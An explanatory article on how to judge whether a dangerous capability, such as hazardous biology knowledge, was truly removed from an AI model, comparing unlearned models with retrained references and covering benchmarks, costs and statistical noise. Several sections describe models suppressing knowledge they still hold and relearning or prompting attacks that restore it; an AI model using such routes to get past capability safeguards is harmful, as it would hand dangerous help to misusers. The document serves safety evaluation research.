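# Choosing a comparison model for judging whether a dangerous capability was removed from an AI model

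## The claim being tested and the model to compare against

Machine unlearning changes a trained AI model so that it behaves as if it had never seen some part of its training data. It began as a way to protect privacy. European law gives people a right to have their personal data erased, and researchers wanted to honour such requests without retraining a whole model each time. Safety researchers have since tried to remove dangerous capabilities in the same way, such as expert knowledge of pathogens. When a developer announces that such a capability is gone, the obvious check is to train the model again without the relevant data and compare the two. Retraining a large model is rarely affordable, so evaluators look for a cheaper substitute. The choice of substitute depends on exactly what the developer has claimed.

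### How a capability gets into a model, and ways to get it out

A language model is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. During training, the program repeatedly predicts the next word of a text, and the training procedure shifts the parameters slightly to make the actual next word more probable. (Prediction error is usually measured in nats; a higher value means the model gave the text a lower probability.) A model predicts the next word of a virology paper better if its parameters encode some virology, so training on many such papers stores virology in the parameters, mixed in with everything else the model learns. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the same example, noting that a model trained on virology papers may be more able to help with harmful biology. However, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes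 that early language models sometimes picked up knowledge that seemed to be absent from their training data.

The forget data are the training data whose influence the developer wants to remove, and the forget domain is the subject area in which the developer wants to remove the model's knowledge. The retain data are all the other training data, whose influence the developer wants to keep.

Data filtering removes the forget data before training starts. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) uses a blocklist of terms to pick out suspicious documents, then a small classifier to judge them. This process uses less than one percent of the computing power needed for training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, filtering appears to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. Filtering does not help a developer whose model is already trained.

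Unlearning starts from the finished model. One common method, gradient ascent, runs the training step backwards on the forget data, so the model gets worse at predicting it. Another, representation misdirection, pushes the model's internal signals towards random noise when it processes text from the forget domain. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reviews both methods and reports that gradient ascent tends to damage unrelated knowledge, and that much of the effect of misdirection seems to come from the injected noise, so the knowledge may still be in the model.

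Suppression stops a model from showing knowledge that it still has. Some developers do this on purpose, by training a model to refuse or by filtering its answers. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, calls suppression the more pragmatic option because complete erasure is hard to guarantee. Suppression becomes a problem when the developer meant to remove the knowledge.

Restricting access controls who can use which of a model's capabilities without changing the model. In November 2026, the AI company Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Claude Fable 5.2 has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations in biomedical research or cybersecurity can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026),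 an earlier announcement, explains that the safeguards in the June version sent queries on some topics to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answered instead. Tests of Fable 5 on those topics therefore measured Opus 4.8. The capability remained in the underlying model's parameters, and Mythos customers could use at least some of it.

A developer can also combine the approaches. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced a widely used set of multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and cyber hazards, suggested serving an unlearned model to the public and the original to approved users such as virologists. Access rules offer no protection once outsiders have a copy of the parameters, as they normally do when a model's weights are downloadable. This is one reason it matters whether a capability is really gone.

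### A low score is weak evidence of removal

A hypothetical test has 100 questions about pathogens, with four options each. Guessing alone gets 25 right on average. The original model has learned the answers to 60 questions, guesses at the other 40 and gets 10 of those right, so it scores 70.

Now suppose the developer could produce a retrained reference, a model trained by the same procedure on only the retain data. This model never saw a virology paper, but it learned the answers to 28 of the questions from ordinary biology, medicine and news articles. Guessing on the other 72 adds 18 correct answers, for a score of 46. This score is the baseline, the level to expect of a model that never saw the forget data.

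The developer's press release says the capability is gone, but the unlearned model's score of 25 is 21 points below that of a model that was never trained on the data. With 100 questions, luck typically moves each score by four or five points, so it is unlikely to explain the gap. The unlearned model now fails on questions that could be answered from a general biology textbook. Either it is suppressing the whole topic, or the method has damaged knowledge that the developer meant to keep. A score of 10 would be even stranger. If the model picked an option every time and did that much worse than guessing, it would have to be avoiding the right answers, which requires some information about which they are.

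A score of 46 would not show that the capability was removed either. The original model would also score about 46 if a filter blocked 34 of the 100 questions at random, since it would answer the other 66 and get 70 percent of them right. The capability would still be in its parameters. This is why evaluators also look at stronger evidence, such as how fast the capability returns when the model gets a little more training.

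### Exact and approximate unlearning

The formal definitions build the retrained reference in. Call the full training data D, the forget data F and the retain data R, so that R is D without F. Training involves chance, in the starting parameters and in the order of the examples, and two runs on the same data give slightly different models. The definitions therefore compare distributions of models instead of single models. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, set them out as follows. Let Θ_R be the random model that comes from training on R, and Θ′ the random model that comes from training on D and then unlearning F. Unlearning is exact if the two have the same distribution:

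L(Θ′) = L(Θ_R)

It is approximate, with tolerance τ, if the distance between the distributions is no larger than τ:

Dist(L(Θ′), L(Θ_R)) ≤ τ

The evaluator chooses the distance. It can compare parameters, or it can compare behaviour, for instance the answers to a fixed set of prompts. A popular choice comes from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much a result may depend on one person's data. For every set S of possible outcomes, both of these must hold:

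Pr[Θ′ ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[Θ_R ∈ S] + δ

Pr[Θ_R ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[Θ′ ∈ S] + δ

Small values of ε and δ mean a close match. If ε is 0.1, δ is 0.01, and 10 percent of retrained models would score above 50 on the pathogen test, then between about 8 and 12 percent of unlearned models must score above 50. Or let S be "refuses every question on the test". If no retrained model would do that, at most 1 percent of unlearned models may do it. A model that always refuses therefore fails the definition, even if it looks safe.

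No evaluator can check every S, especially when the model is large and there is at most one retrained reference. Practical tests instead compare a few chosen behaviours.

### Two claims that sound alike

People often infer, without noticing, that "the model cannot do this," a claim about what it can do today, from "the influence of these documents is gone," a claim about its history. That inference is safe only if nothing in the retain data supports the same capability.

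*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the gap with a toy dataset of shapes. The forget data are two circles and a star, and the rest of the dataset contains many circles but few stars. Retraining without those three shapes removes their influence, but the retrained model still recognises the two circles and fails only on the star.

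The underlying quantity is the memorisation score, which is the probability that a model gets an example right after training on it, minus the probability after training on everything else. The score is high for the star but near zero for a circle, so the correct way to remove a circle's influence is to leave the model unchanged. One virology paper among thousands that repeat the same findings is much like a circle, and a developer could truthfully say that its influence is negligible without changing any parameters.

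One response is to widen the forget data until they contain every example of the concept. Triantafillou and colleagues define this as a separate task with its own reference model, which is retrained without anything that conveys the concept, whether or not the developer had identified it. The two claims are then closer but still different, because a model can build a capability from other things it has learned. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that a high-school chemistry curriculum contains enough to derive the formulas of toxic molecules, and few people want a model without high-school chemistry. The paper also describes CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on openly licensed pictures, with no unlicensed studio images of Mickey Mouse. It still draws a recognisable Mickey Mouse because its training data included people's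 holiday photographs from Disney World.

### Measuring the overlap

Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) built DUSK, a benchmark with a controlled amount of overlap between the forget and retain data. They invented 120 professors and wrote five documents in different styles, such as an interview and a career timeline. Every document covers the same 60 professors plus 12 who appear nowhere else. They trained an existing model, LLaMA-3-8B, on all five documents, chose one document as the forget data, and tried nine unlearning methods. Retraining a reference model was practical here because it took only a short extra round of training on the other four documents. The scores below measure word overlap with the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 100.

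| Model | Facts only in the forget document | Facts in all five documents | Facts only in the other documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.8 | 98.6 | 88.7 |
| Retrained reference | 5.2 | 98.3 | 84.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.3 | 50.7 | 52.5 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 43.0 | 73.4 | 69.6 |
| Representation misdirection | 55.1 | 74.0 | 64.0 |

The retrained reference was not trained on the forget document, but it still answers questions about 60 of the 72 professors in that document almost perfectly. Anyone testing the claim "the model cannot answer questions about these people" would therefore count the ideal result as a failure.

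All nine unlearning methods left more of the forget-only facts than the retrained reference has, and all nine destroyed shared facts that the reference keeps. The exact mix depends on the stopping rule. The experimenters ran each method until the score in the last column first fell below 70, so some damage was certain. A test with questions spread evenly across the 72 professors would have hidden both problems. The gradient-ascent model would have averaged about 46 and the reference about 83, so gradient ascent would seem to have forgotten much better, although it retains more than four times as many of the forget-only facts.

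Overlap also occurs within single questions. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025), who created the BLUR benchmark, ask how a model that has unlearned bioweapons should respond to a question about Botox as a migraine treatment. Botox's active ingredient, botulinum toxin, is also a potential weapon. Under the influence claim, the model should do whatever the retrained reference does, which presumably means answering if the retain data include ordinary medical texts. Under the capability claim, someone has to decide whether the model should answer.

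Two of their experiments show that current methods can handle such mixtures badly. In the first, they attached a forget question to a harmless question and scored the harmless part of the answer. For a model that had unlearned the Harry Potter books by gradient ascent, overlap with the original model's answer fell from 0.31 to 0.14. Their main results do not include the original model's score on the doubled questions, so some of that drop may come from asking two things at once. In the second, cleaner experiment, they took general-knowledge multiple-choice questions and replaced one wrong option with a term from the forget domain, leaving the right answer unchanged. Most methods held up well, but the accuracy of the model treated with representation misdirection fell from 61 to 50 percent. An unfamiliar word among the wrong options would be unlikely to mislead a model that had never seen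 the forget data, so this drop looks like suppression triggered by the vocabulary.

### Whether "unlearning" should mean matching a retrained model

Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for removing the influence of a precisely specified forget set. The test is how similar the resulting model is to one retrained without that set. They use other names for refusal training, output filters, editing facts and scrambling internal signals.

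They argue in part that a request like "forget how to make a bomb" has no natural boundary. It could cover only step-by-step instructions or a good deal of chemistry, so deciding what it covers is a policy choice. They also blame the loose usage for bad tests. TOFU, a benchmark of fictitious authors, came with a retrained reference model, but several later papers used TOFU without that model and counted any failure to reproduce the answers as success.

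Under their position, unlearning may have to reduce a model's general abilities, which developers may not like. Suppose a company trained a model on mathematical reasoning that it had no permission to use, and the model became better at mathematics in general. If a model retrained without that material would be worse at mathematics, the unlearned model has to be worse too, so blocking the original problems is not enough.

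The objection to this standard, at least for dangerous capabilities, is that safety needs an absolute limit. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September versions of Fable and Mythos uses such limits. CB-1 is the ability to meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesise a known weapon, and the higher threshold, CB-2, is the ability to functionally replace the rare experts needed to make novel weapons. Anthropic judged that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Neither definition depends on training data. If a model retrained without virology papers could still give that sort of help, an unlearned model that matched it perfectly would fully meet the standard of Yoon and colleagues and still be dangerous. Barez and colleagues expect something like this to happen, since models may rebuild a capability by recombining harmless knowledge. The problem probably grows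 as models improve, because a model that reasons better can do more with the same textbooks, which raises the baseline.

Yoon and colleagues do not object to absolute limits as a goal, but they ask for a different name and a different test. Triantafillou and colleagues, writing within a few months of them, use nearly the reverse vocabulary. They call the removal of specific examples "untraining" and keep "unlearning" for the removal of a whole concept. The word "unlearning" in a developer's announcement therefore doesn't show which reference the developer had in mind, and a reader has to find out.

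Each side is right about a different claim. "We removed it" is a causal claim, and only a comparison with a model that never had the data can support it. A threshold test can't, because a model whose capability was only suppressed may pass the test and then fail it after further training. "It is not dangerous" does require a threshold test, because the comparison model may be dangerous too. A developer who says that a dangerous capability has been removed is usually understood to be making both claims, and should provide evidence for both.

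Retraining is expensive, and Yoon and colleagues accept that nobody will retrain the largest models for every test. They ask evaluators to use the best available stand-in for the baseline, such as a smaller retrained model or a checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training) from before it saw the forget data, and to state what the stand-in approximates and what it does not.

### What to write down before testing

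An evaluator who runs the tests before defining the claim can nearly always interpret the claim in a way that the results support. Four things therefore need to be decided before testing.

1. *The forget data.* A list of documents, or a rule that picks them out, such as a particular filter at a particular setting. "Virology" is not a list. Bogen and colleagues show that a boundary can be too narrow, so that duplicates and close relatives of the documents stay in, or so wide that the model loses things nobody wanted to remove. Some capabilities have no boundary at all: Triantafillou and colleagues give edge detection in images, which a model could learn from almost any picture. For these there is nothing sensible to retrain without, and only an absolute limit can apply.

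2. *The capability.* The tasks, in enough detail that two people would agree on whether a model had done them. Recalling facts about a pathogen is one thing and planning a laboratory procedure is another, and a model may lose the facts and still put together a plan from general biology.

3. *The claim.* Influence, capability or both. For influence, the evaluator names the retrained reference that would settle the matter, even if nobody will ever build it, because the quality of a stand-in depends on how well it imitates that particular model. For capability, the evaluator names the threshold and how hard the testers may try to get past any suppression, including whether they may train the model further.

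4. *The tolerance.* How far from the baseline still counts as a match, in the units of the test, and in both directions. On the invented pathogen test this might read "between 41 and 51". An evaluator who sets only an upper limit will pass the model that scored 25. The range also cannot sensibly be narrower than the ordinary difference between two retrained models that differ only by chance, or a perfect removal could fail.

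## What a retrained model shows, what it costs and how much it varies

A retrained reference isolates the effect of the forget data only if everything else about the two training runs is the same.

### How to build one

The reference needs the same architecture, training settings and number of tokens (words or pieces of words) as the original model. The token count is easy to get wrong. If a filter removes eight percent of the documents and training stops when the rest run out, the reference gets less training and will probably score lower on everything, including virology. *Deep Ignorance* trained every model on 550 billion tokens, so it used some of the filtered models' data twice.

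The removed documents also have to be replaced, and the choice of replacement affects the baseline. General web text would leave the reference model with less science in its training data than the original had, while extra biology would make it better at questions that a textbook can answer. For one of its filters, *Deep Ignorance* used documents that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had then cleared, which kept the share of scientific text about the same. No replacement rule is right in general, so the one used belongs in the written claim.

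The retained documents should keep their original places in the training order, with replacements where documents were removed. Any later training, such as training to follow instructions, also has to match the original model's, and its data has to be filtered too. If the later training differs, the reference might fail multiple-choice questions only because it has seen fewer of them. *Deep Ignorance* checked for this by training a filtered and an unfiltered model on 98,764 additional multiple-choice documents. Both gained about two points on the biology test, and the gap between them stayed just under ten points.

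Many benchmarks, including DUSK, make the retrained reference by giving an existing model a short round of extra training instead of training one from scratch. In *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained one copy of an existing model on the forget and retain data together, and another copy on the retain data alone. The second copy is their retrained reference. This works if the existing model wasn't already trained on the forget data, so they used news articles published after its release. It doesn't work for virology, which is scattered through the text that nearly every model is first trained on, so the reference for virology has to be trained from random parameters.

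### What one reference costs

The cost of retraining depends on the number of arithmetic operations, how fast the chips perform them, and the hourly price of a chip. *Deep Ignorance* gives the number of operations and the chip speed for a model with about 7 billion parameters. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* put the price of a one-year rental of an H100, a common AI chip, at $2.35 an hour in March 2026, up from $1.70 in October 2025.

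8.32 × 6.86 billion parameters × 550 billion tokens ≈ 3.14 × 10²² operations

3.14 × 10²² ÷ (5.58 × 10¹⁴ per second × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 15,600 chip-hours

15,600 × $2.35 ≈ $37,000

The multiplier is usually about 6, but it is higher here because these runs repeated some calculations to save memory. On 128 chips the job takes about five days. The whole project, which included many models, ran under a $476,000 computing contract. The team stopped at 550 billion tokens, which is not much text, because the unfiltered model had passed 50 percent on the biology test. A run of 10 trillion tokens would cost 18 times as much, or about $670,000.

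For the frontier, 10²⁶ operations is a reasonable starting point. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, identified Grok-3, from February 2025, as the first model in its data above that level, and projected about 30 by the start of 2027. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that large runs achieve 15 to 35 percent of a chip's theoretical peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. At 35 percent:

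10²⁶ ÷ (9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.35 × 3,600) ≈ 80 million chip-hours

80 million × $2.35 ≈ $190 million

At 15 percent, the cost is $440 million. Even the cheaper run would occupy 100,000 chips for a month. These figures are consistent with a chart of Epoch AI's cost estimates in Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, where the most expensive run up to July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

Training a reference model is expensive, but developers already spend far more on experiments. Denain and Wu report that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final training runs of released models. A reference needs no new experiments, so training one for every released model would have added roughly 10 percent to the $5 billion. One per model is not enough, though, because each forget domain needs its own reference, and the evaluator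 needs several per domain to know how much they vary by chance.

### The fullest public case

*Deep Ignorance*, by researchers at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, is the closest public example of a full set of retrained comparison models. Its blocklist contains 6,178 terms, which a language model extracted from research papers on dangerous biology. Documents containing at least two of these terms were flagged, which was 8.4 percent of the documents in the main training stage. A strict filter removed every flagged document, while a looser one used a classifier to clear some of them. Training had two stages, the first on 500 billion tokens of web text and the second on 50 billion tokens with more science and more instructions. Either filter could be used in each stage, giving four combinations.

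The team first had to fix WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the WMDP questions, because a model that always picks the longest answer gets 46 percent on it. They removed 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly without seeing the question, which left 868. They also made a completion version with 1,076 questions, which hides the list of options and checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability. Guessing gets 25 percent on either version.

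| Filter in main stage / final stage | Multiple choice | Completion | General tests (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None / none | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Strict / strict | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Strict / loose | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |
| Loose / loose | 35.3 | 25.7 | 57.4 |
| Loose / strict | 36.8 | 25.2 | 56.2 |

Filtering lowered scores by six to nine points on multiple choice and ten to twelve on completion, with little change in general ability. The baseline is therefore about 35 on multiple choice and about 25 on completion, for the same models and subject. An evaluator who assumed that a model without the knowledge scores 25 would be right about completion but ten points too low on multiple choice. Ordinary biology knowledge and leftover test-taking tricks probably account for those ten points.

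The twins also help reveal suppression. The team applied circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal signals on forget-domain text, to the unfiltered model. Its multiple-choice score fell slightly below those of the filtered models. As on the invented pathogen test, a score below the baseline is a reason to suspect suppression, and two further tests supported that suspicion. When the team trained the models a little more on ordinary Wikipedia text, the circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores didn't change. When the team gave the models a passage containing the answer, the filtered models mostly answered correctly, since a model can read a paragraph about virology without having studied the subject, but circuit breaking interfered with answering.

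The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject by training them for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the dangerous-biology papers. The filtered models resisted this better than any of the suppressed ones, and earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps. But the team says 10,000 steps is not very much, and the attack took about 17 hours on two chips. No model withstood further training combined with a helpful passage. All the models are the same size, and the filtering gap may be different in a larger one.

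### When the filter misses something

If the reference model was trained on some of the forget data, its score is too high and the test is too lenient. On the pathogen test, the true baseline was 46 and the evaluator accepted anything from 41 to 51. Suppose the filter misses some of the forget data and the reference scores 52 instead. The same tolerance now runs from 47 to 57, so an unlearned model that scores 55 passes, although it is nine points above the true baseline.

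*Deep Ignorance* reports that its blocklist caught about 98 percent of the documents it should have. That figure comes mostly from scientific papers and versions of them that a language model had rewritten as lectures, exams and articles. It barely changed on a mix that included ordinary web pages, but the team had drawn those pages from ones the blocklist had already flagged, so they could not include any it had missed. Nobody knows how much dangerous biology got through in forum posts or in documents with unusual vocabulary. The missed 2 percent of documents may also contain much more than 2 percent of the knowledge, if they repeat facts found in the other 98 percent.

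Filters also remove documents they should keep. In the same two tests, only 58 and 44 percent of the documents that the blocklist flagged were forget data. Removing the others deprives the reference model of ordinary biology data, which lowers the baseline and may cause a genuine removal to fail the comparison. The team accepted this because they were building a safeguard and preferred to remove too much. An evaluator who wants an accurate baseline has no reason to share that preference.

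One remedy is to train one reference model with a loose filter and another with a strict one, and treat the two scores as a range. The four filtered models in the table score within three points of each other on both tests, which is encouraging. However, all four depend on the same blocklist, so a document it missed could be in the training data of all four.

### One reference is one draw

A number called the seed determines the starting parameters and the order of the documents. Running the same procedure with a different seed produces a different reference, with somewhat different scores. This variation is called replication noise, and a single reference isn't enough to estimate it.

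In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) ran an experiment that is impractical for large models. They trained 32 copies of GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters, using each of eight seeds with four versions of the data. The four copies from each seed were bit-for-bit identical for the first 199 of 9,536 steps. At step 200, Speck and Shepard replaced one of the 256 rows of training text for three of the copies. The new row contained a passage about a real stand-in drummer for the Beatles for one copy, a passage about an invented Beatles pianist for another, and random characters for the third. The fourth copy, the twin, continued training on the original data.

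Fifty steps later, the models that had seen a passage predicted it better than the models that had seen the other one, by 0.039 nats for the pianist and 0.044 for the drummer. By the end of training, neither difference was detectable. But by then some of the altered models had shifted by 0.052 nats from their twins on a passage they had never seen, in all eight seeds. Speck and Shepard attribute this to drift that all the altered runs shared. The shift is larger than the original effect of reading the passage, so anyone who compared an altered model only with its twin could have mistaken it for a memory. Speck and Shepard avoided this mistake by comparing the two altered models with each other.

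The experiment also shows why an evaluator should compare models' behaviour rather than their parameters. By the end of training, changing one row had moved a model's parameters 44 percent as far from its twin's as a different seed would have, and a row of random characters moved them as far as a row of English prose did. Yet the models predicted ordinary text almost equally well. When Speck and Shepard averaged the parameters of an altered model and its twin in various proportions, prediction error rose by at most about 0.15 nats, compared with 4.9 for two models from different seeds.

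Keeping the seed and the data order the same removes less noise than one might expect. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained 300-million-parameter models in groups of five. The standard deviation of the prediction error was 0.0082 nats when both the starting parameters and the data order varied, and 0.0076 when only the starting parameters did. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) likewise found that models with 1.3 billion parameters still varied a lot on benchmarks when the data order was fixed. Differences between matched models can be steadier than the models' scores. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), the untreated model's average varied by 0.5 points across three seeds, but the gain from the treatment varied by only 0.2. Speck and Shepard found almost no benefit from pairing runs by seed, but their measure was already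 a distance from a same-seed twin, so there may have been little shared random variation left to remove.

The best figures for larger models come from *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (Madaan, Singh and colleagues, 2024), which reports results for ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their starting parameters. The standard deviation of their scores was 0.2 points on HellaSwag (10,042 questions about everyday situations), 0.8 on ARC-Challenge (1,165 science questions) and 2.2 on COPA (100 questions). Later training may add more variation. In the fine-tuning runs of *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variation between random seeds was about twice the error that comes from having only 1,000 test questions.

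### The smallest difference worth interpreting

If unlearning works perfectly, the unlearned model is like one more draw from the same distribution as the references. Call the standard deviation of that distribution *s*. The difference between two draws has a standard deviation of √2 × *s*, so if scores roughly follow a bell curve, 95 percent of differences will be smaller than

1.96 × √2 × *s* ≈ 2.8 × *s*

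With the ARC-Challenge figure of 0.8, that is 2.2 points. Anything smaller could easily be chance.

The *Deep Ignorance* multiple-choice test has a similar number of questions and similar scores, so 0.8 is a fair guess for *s* there too. If so, the filtering gap of six to nine points is far too large to be luck, but most of the differences among the four filtered models could be. That would explain why the strictest combination did not get the lowest multiple-choice score. The 0.8 still comes from a different test, because the team has only one model for each combination of filters and can't estimate *s* from that.

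An evaluator who trains *k* references can estimate *s* directly and compare the unlearned model with their average. The threshold becomes

*t* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*k*)

where *t* is a multiplier from standard statistical tables that allows for the uncertainty in *s* itself. With eight references the threshold is about 2.5 × *s*. With three it is about 5 × *s*, because three models say little about how much models vary. If *s* is 0.8, that is 4 points, or about half the filtering gap on the multiple-choice test. An unlearned model that had kept nearly half of what filtering removes could pass.

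"No significant difference" means little unless we know how large a difference the test could have detected. Speck and Shepard report the smallest true effect their design would detect 80 percent of the time. For general text it was 0.0013 nats. For the pianist passage it was 0.025, below the 0.039 they had measured earlier, so they would probably have detected that effect if it had lasted. For the drummer passage it was 0.079, well above the earlier 0.044, so finding no significant difference there is uninformative. The thresholds for the two passages are roughly 20 and 60 times the one for general text, presumably because each passage is only 194 tokens long. Forget-domain tests are often just as short and narrow, so an evaluator has to measure the noise on the forget-domain test itself.

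Few developers will train even three reference models. *Signal and Noise* (2025) suggests estimating the variation between runs from the last few checkpoints of a single run, which takes less compute. Those checkpoints share their starting parameters and nearly all their data, so the estimate may be too low. Public training runs will not help much at large sizes either. According to *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026), the only public collection with several seeds and several checkpoints per run stops at 410 million parameters.

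### Measuring the distance to the reference

An evaluator who has a reference model must still choose what to compare. Lee and colleagues check whether the unlearned model can recite the forget data, whether it can answer questions about them, and whether an outsider could tell that they were in the training set. Their other three criteria concern damage to other abilities and repeated or larger removals. On news articles, the retrained model scored 20.8 for recitation and 33.1 for questions, measured by word overlap, even though it had never seen the articles, because some of the words are easy to guess. The model unlearned with gradient ascent scored zero on both, which the benchmark counts as success, but it also scored zero on the retain data.

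The third check works in both directions. A statistical test looks at how familiar each text seems to the model, judging by its least probable words. AUC is the chance that a random forget text looks less familiar than a random text that was never in training. It should be near 0.5 if the model has never seen either. The measure compares the unlearned model with the retrained one:

PrivLeak = (AUC of unlearned model − AUC of retrained model) ÷ AUC of retrained model

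A negative value means that the forget data still look too familiar, and a positive value means that they look unusually unfamiliar, which also reveals the removal. The original model scored −99.8 percent. Lee and colleagues accept values within five percent of zero, but they chose that tolerance without measuring how much retrained models differ from one another. Gradient ascent narrowly missed it, at 5.2 percent, even though the resulting model could no longer do anything useful, so matching a retrained model on one behaviour is not enough.

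Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, object to any measure that depends on a fixed list of answers. Their example is "forget quality", the usual score for TOFU, a benchmark about fictitious authors. The score compares how strongly the unlearned and retrained models favour a paraphrase of each correct answer over incorrect ones, and zero is ideal. After gradient ascent on one percent of the authors, the score improved from −20.7 to −5.0, yet the model still recited some of the original answers word for word, including one about an author whose father was a florist and whose mother was a game developer. When Cho and colleagues replaced the paraphrases with the original wording, the score fell to −31.

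Their alternative, FADE, lets the models supply the answers. Both models answer each question 100 times, and each then rates the other's answers. If R(x) and U(x) are the probabilities that the retrained and unlearned models give to answer x, then

FADE = average of log(R(x)/U(x)) over R's answers + average of log(U(x)/R(x)) over U's answers

FADE is zero for identical models. Suppose the retrained model has no information about the job of someone's father and outputs "dermatologist" half the time and "photographer" the other half, while the unlearned model outputs "dermatologist" 90 percent of the time and "photographer" 10 percent. FADE is then about 0.88 nats.

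To find the noise floor, Cho and colleagues calculated FADE between retrained models from three different seeds. The probability of a single answer varied widely between seeds. On a question about one invented author's father, the three models' prediction errors for the answer "a professional videographer" were 1.2, 2.8 and 6.4 nats, or probabilities of about 30, 6 and 0.2 percent. But all three models spread probability over much the same professions, so the overall distance between them was small. The unlearned models gave those answers far lower probabilities, with an error of 14 nats or more for the videographer. They tended to refuse or to repeat one word endlessly. None of the five unlearning methods reduced the distance to the noise floor, and two left the model further from the retrained model than it had been before unlearning.

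The same thing happened with image generators. Retrained models that had never seen a Van Gogh painting drew "Van Gogh style" pictures in a consistent but wrong style, and differed from each other by a FADE of only 1.9. The original model had a FADE of 108 from the retrained one. The four unlearned models were even farther from it, at 149 to 328, although two of them passed the benchmark's own test almost perfectly.

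FADE is a good test of the influence claim, but it requires at least one retrained model, and more than one to set the floor. It also doesn't show in what way a model differs from the retrained one. A model that refuses every question, one that produces gibberish and one that retains all the knowledge can all get high (bad) scores, and for a dangerous capability the difference between them matters a great deal. An evaluator who gets a high score has to read the sampled answers, or use a signed measure such as PrivLeak, to find out which kind of model it is.

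## What to measure on both models

An unlearned model can match its retrained reference on one measurement and differ sharply from it on another. *Compared to What?* (Kaleem, 2026) showed this with small models whose contents were known for certain.

Kaleem invented 156 people, each born in one of 12 cities, and trained models on 108 of them. Facts about 48 of those 108 were the forget data, so the retrained references learned only about the other 60. Kaleem also built models that could only suppress the facts, because unlearning was restricted to their upper layers and the lower ones still encoded every birthplace. A measurement must distinguish these models from the references to support a claim of removal.

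Accuracy on questions about the birthplaces did not distinguish them. The table shows three other measurements on Kaleem's larger model, which has 596 million parameters, though some ranges also cover the smaller one. Each number is the chance that a random forget fact scores higher in the tested model than a random forget fact does in the reference, so 0.5 means no difference. A probe is a simple classifier used to predict the answer from a model's internal signals.

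| Measurement | Suppressed by design | Negative preference optimisation | Representation misdirection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.83–0.88 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.50 |
| Probability of the correct answer | 0.10–0.17 | 0.10–0.17 | 0.10–0.17 |
| Gain from relearning | 0.65–0.80 | 0.58–0.61 | 0.82 |

In the relearning test, the model treated with representation misdirection regained the facts faster than the original model did, yet an evaluator who used only the probe would conclude that the facts had been removed. Kaleem ran the relearning test on only one reference, so the last row has no estimate of replication noise, but 0.82 is far from 0.5.

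### Answers to questions

Accuracy is easy to measure and close to what ordinary users experience, but it doesn't detect knowledge that a model still has and suppresses. It also depends heavily on the format of the questions. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) attached an optimised prompt to hazardous-biology questions for an unlearned model. The model scored 53.9 percent when they compared the probabilities of the letters A to D, but 26.3 percent when they checked the text of its answers. They recommend reporting results in several formats. Each format needs its own baseline, since the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* scored higher on multiple choice than on completion.

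Some ways of scoring answers detect a model's knowledge more reliably than others. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) trained 30 models on facts about invented authors and 30 similar models without those facts, then checked how well 12 metrics separated the two groups. Word overlap with the correct answer ranked a model with the facts above one without them 79 percent of the time. The truth ratio, which compares the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers, did so 95 percent of the time.

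### The probability of the correct answer

The probability a model assigns to the right answer can rise from 5 to 20 percent without that answer becoming its first choice. Measuring this probability therefore detects partial knowledge that accuracy misses, but it requires access to the model's probabilities.

Comparing the log-probability of the correct answer on both models also detects excessive forgetting. A model that was never trained on data about a person should not rate that person's birthplace below other cities. But Kaleem found that representation misdirection lowered the log-probability of the correct city to 8 nats below the reference's, making the city about 3,000 times less likely. Negative preference optimisation lowered it by 23 to 46 nats. Some of that drop was general damage, because the same models also lowered the log-probabilities of the birthplaces of 48 people whom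 no model had learned about by 10 to 15 nats, and the rest was specific to the forget data. Kaleem cites a similar result by Yang and Yeung, who found a gap of about 2.8 nats in models that had passed a probe-based test.

A gap like this shows that someone has tampered with the model's knowledge of the facts, but not whether the facts are still in the model. A developer can also close the gap by training the model to give the same probabilities as a reference model would.

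### Whole tasks

A dangerous capability is usually the ability to help someone finish a project, not just answer questions. Whole-task tests can therefore find abilities that a model builds from what it learned. Yoon and colleagues want evaluators to test for these abilities as well as for recall.

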